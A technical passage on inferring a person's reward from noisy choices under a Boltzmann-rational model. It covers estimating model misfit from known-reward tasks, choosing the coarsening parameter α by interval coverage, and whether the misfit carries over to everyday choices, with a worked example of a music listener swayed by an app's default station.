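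With more options, part of a bias may be detectable. Suppose the listener makes equal numbers of choices between jazz and pop, pop and folk, and folk and jazz. In the Boltzmann-rational model, the log-odds of choosing the first genre in each pair must add up to zero. If a default lowers the log-odds of jazz against pop by 0.5 and doesn't affect the other pairs, the sum is no longer zero, so no reward fits all three exactly. But the best-fitting reward absorbs most of the bias. If the curvature is about the same for all three pairs, this reward understates her preference for jazz over pop by about 0.33, and the remaining misfit is a third of δ. If the default instead favoured pop by 0.5 in both comparisons that include it, the bias would be indistinguishable from an extra 0.5 of reward for pop.

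As before, the density at the true reward is $e^{-\alpha(\delta - D_{\min})}$ times the density at the peak. An analyst can estimate $D_{\min}$, the misfit at the best-fitting reward, from the choices. But the posterior's error depends on $\delta - D_{\min}$, which is how much better the best-fitting reward fits than the true reward does. The analyst could use $D_{\min}$ to guess this difference, but only by assuming something about how the two are related. Information about $\alpha$ therefore has to come from outside the choices.

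### Estimating the misfit from known rewards

The most promising outside source is a task in which the person pursues a reward the analyst already knows, so he can compare her behaviour with the model's prediction under that reward. Ghosal and colleagues used such tasks to measure β, and the analyst can use the same data to measure δ. No published work appears to measure δ this way, so the method and numbers that follow are new.

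The closest precedent is the set of six labelled cell samples on which Miller and Dunson chose α. Li and colleagues chose their tolerance on the same samples, and they recommend this approach whenever similar data with known answers exist. One value of their tolerance, 1.16, worked best for all six samples, which was not true of α. They measure the misfit of each cluster separately rather than the misfit of the whole model, so how well a tolerance carries over from one dataset to another may depend on how the analyst measures misfit.

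Li and colleagues also give a simple estimator of KL divergence for data with finitely many outcomes, which replaces the true frequencies with the observed ones. For choices in several situations, with a correction for sampling noise, it becomes

$$\hat\delta = \sum_s p(s)\left[\sum_c \hat p(c \mid s)\,\log\frac{\hat p(c \mid s)}{P(c \mid s, r)} \;-\; \frac{J_s - 1}{2k_s}\right]$$

Here $r$ is the known reward, $\hat p(c \mid s)$ is how often the person chose $c$ in situation $s$, $k_s$ is the number of trials in that situation and $J_s$ is the number of options. The weights $p(s)$ should be how often each situation occurs in the data with the unknown reward, not in the test. The correction is needed because observed frequencies never match a prediction exactly, even when the model is right. Without it, 400 trials with a perfectly modelled person would give an average misfit of 0.00125 and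 a suggested α of 800.

Suppose the music service pays the jazz listener to take part in a test on the same app. In each trial, she chooses between two stations that she likes equally. One earns her a bonus worth 1 unit, and the app starts by playing the other one. With β = 1, the model predicts that she will choose the bonus station 73.1% of the time. In 400 trials, she chooses it 249 times, or 62.25%. The uncorrected estimate of the divergence is 0.028 nats and the corrected estimate is 0.027, so α is about 37, close to the value of 36 calculated from her true preference.

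The estimate is imprecise. In a two-option task, its standard error is approximately

$$\left|\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}\right|\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{k}}$$

where $q$ is the predicted share and $k$ the number of trials. This gives 0.012 for 400 trials, nearly half of the estimate. A 95% interval for her long-run share runs from 57.5% to 67.0%, which corresponds to a misfit between 0.056 and 0.009 and an α between about 18 and 110. The difference matters. With α = 18, the posterior interval from her 10,000 everyday choices contains her true preference of 1, but with α = 110 it stops at about 0.89. A cautious analyst would use a value near the lower end. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the misfit would take about 7,500 trials, so pooling data from many people may be more practical.

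The same test shows the direction of the bias. Her log-odds are 0.50 ± 0.10 lower than predicted, and an analyst who added this back to her everyday log-odds would estimate Δ at 1.00 ± 0.10. This is much better than the result from coarsening, but the correction assumes that the same shift affects her everyday choices. If the everyday app instead started on jazz, her log-odds there would be 1.5, and the correction would raise the estimate to 2, doubling the error. Coarsening uses only the size of the misfit, and with α = 37 the interval around 1.5 would still contain 1.

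### Choosing α by coverage of known rewards

If the analyst has data from many people whose rewards are known, he can choose α without first setting δ. He computes a 95% interval for each person's reward from the power posterior, without using the known reward, and adjusts α until 95% of the intervals contain the true reward. This is Syring and Martin's procedure, except that they check whether the intervals contain an estimate of the best-fitting parameter rather than the true reward.

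Suppose people's biases shift their log-odds by amounts that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. With one unknown and a flat prior, the estimate has two sources of error, sampling noise and bias, and their variances add:

$$\frac{1}{n\,p(1-p)} + \tau^2$$

The power posterior with ζ = α/(α + *n*) has variance

$$\frac{1}{n\zeta\,p(1-p)} = \frac{1}{n\,p(1-p)} + \frac{1}{\alpha\,p(1-p)}$$

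The two are equal for any *n* if α = 1/(τ² *p*(1 − *p*)). So if *p*(1 − *p*) is about the same for everyone, an α that gives the right coverage after 100 choices also gives it after 10,000, which a fixed power could not do.

With τ = 0.5 and *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.2, the right α is 20. The average misfit is about 0.025 nats. Setting α to one divided by the average misfit would therefore give 40, and 95% intervals would contain the true reward only about 83% of the time. For *d* unknowns, the rule is α = *d*/(2 × average misfit). This assumes that the errors in the estimates vary between people in the same proportions as the posterior does.

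Checking coverage requires data from many people. With 100 people, an observed coverage of 95% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, which is precise enough to rule out a true coverage of 83% but not 92%. Their biases must also differ, because if everyone has the same bias, no value of α gives 95% coverage in large samples. If people's biases have a shared part, the analyst should subtract it and use coarsening for the remaining variation.

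### Whether the misfit carries over

All of this assumes that the misfit is about the same when the reward is unknown as when it is known. But the misfit changes with the size of the reward, even if a person's bias stays the same. The table shows this for the weak default, which lowers the log-odds by 0.5, and for a careless listener whose β is 0.5. The model assumes β = 1 and no default.

| Reward difference | Misfit from the default | Misfit from carelessness |
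|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| 2 | 0.017 | 0.083 |

An analyst who tested only differences of 1 would get the same α for both listeners. If their everyday choices involved differences of 2, that α would be somewhat cautious for the listener influenced by the default but three times too large for the careless one. The test should therefore cover the range of stakes in people's everyday choices. Varying the stakes also helps identify the kind of bias, because the default lowers the log-odds by the same amount at every stake, whereas carelessness halves them.

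The test should also reproduce the everyday conditions that cause errors, such as defaults, time pressure and distractions. A listener who is being paid may consider a choice she would normally make without thinking. That would make the misfit look too small and α too large. Addiction and procrastination are harder to reproduce, because they depend on rewards and delays that a short test lacks. A smoker who earns points for choosing one button over another may behave exactly as the model predicts and still smoke against his own interests.

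The analyst can partly test the assumption by choosing α on some known-reward tasks and checking coverage on others. Preferably, the two sets of tasks would differ in the same ways that the test differs from everyday life. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, a measured β carried over well between rewards for short-sighted people but not for optimists, and the misfit could likewise carry over for some kinds of people but not others. If coverage fails on the new tasks, α doesn't carry over, but even if it holds, the analyst still has to assume that people's own goals resemble the ones he assigned.
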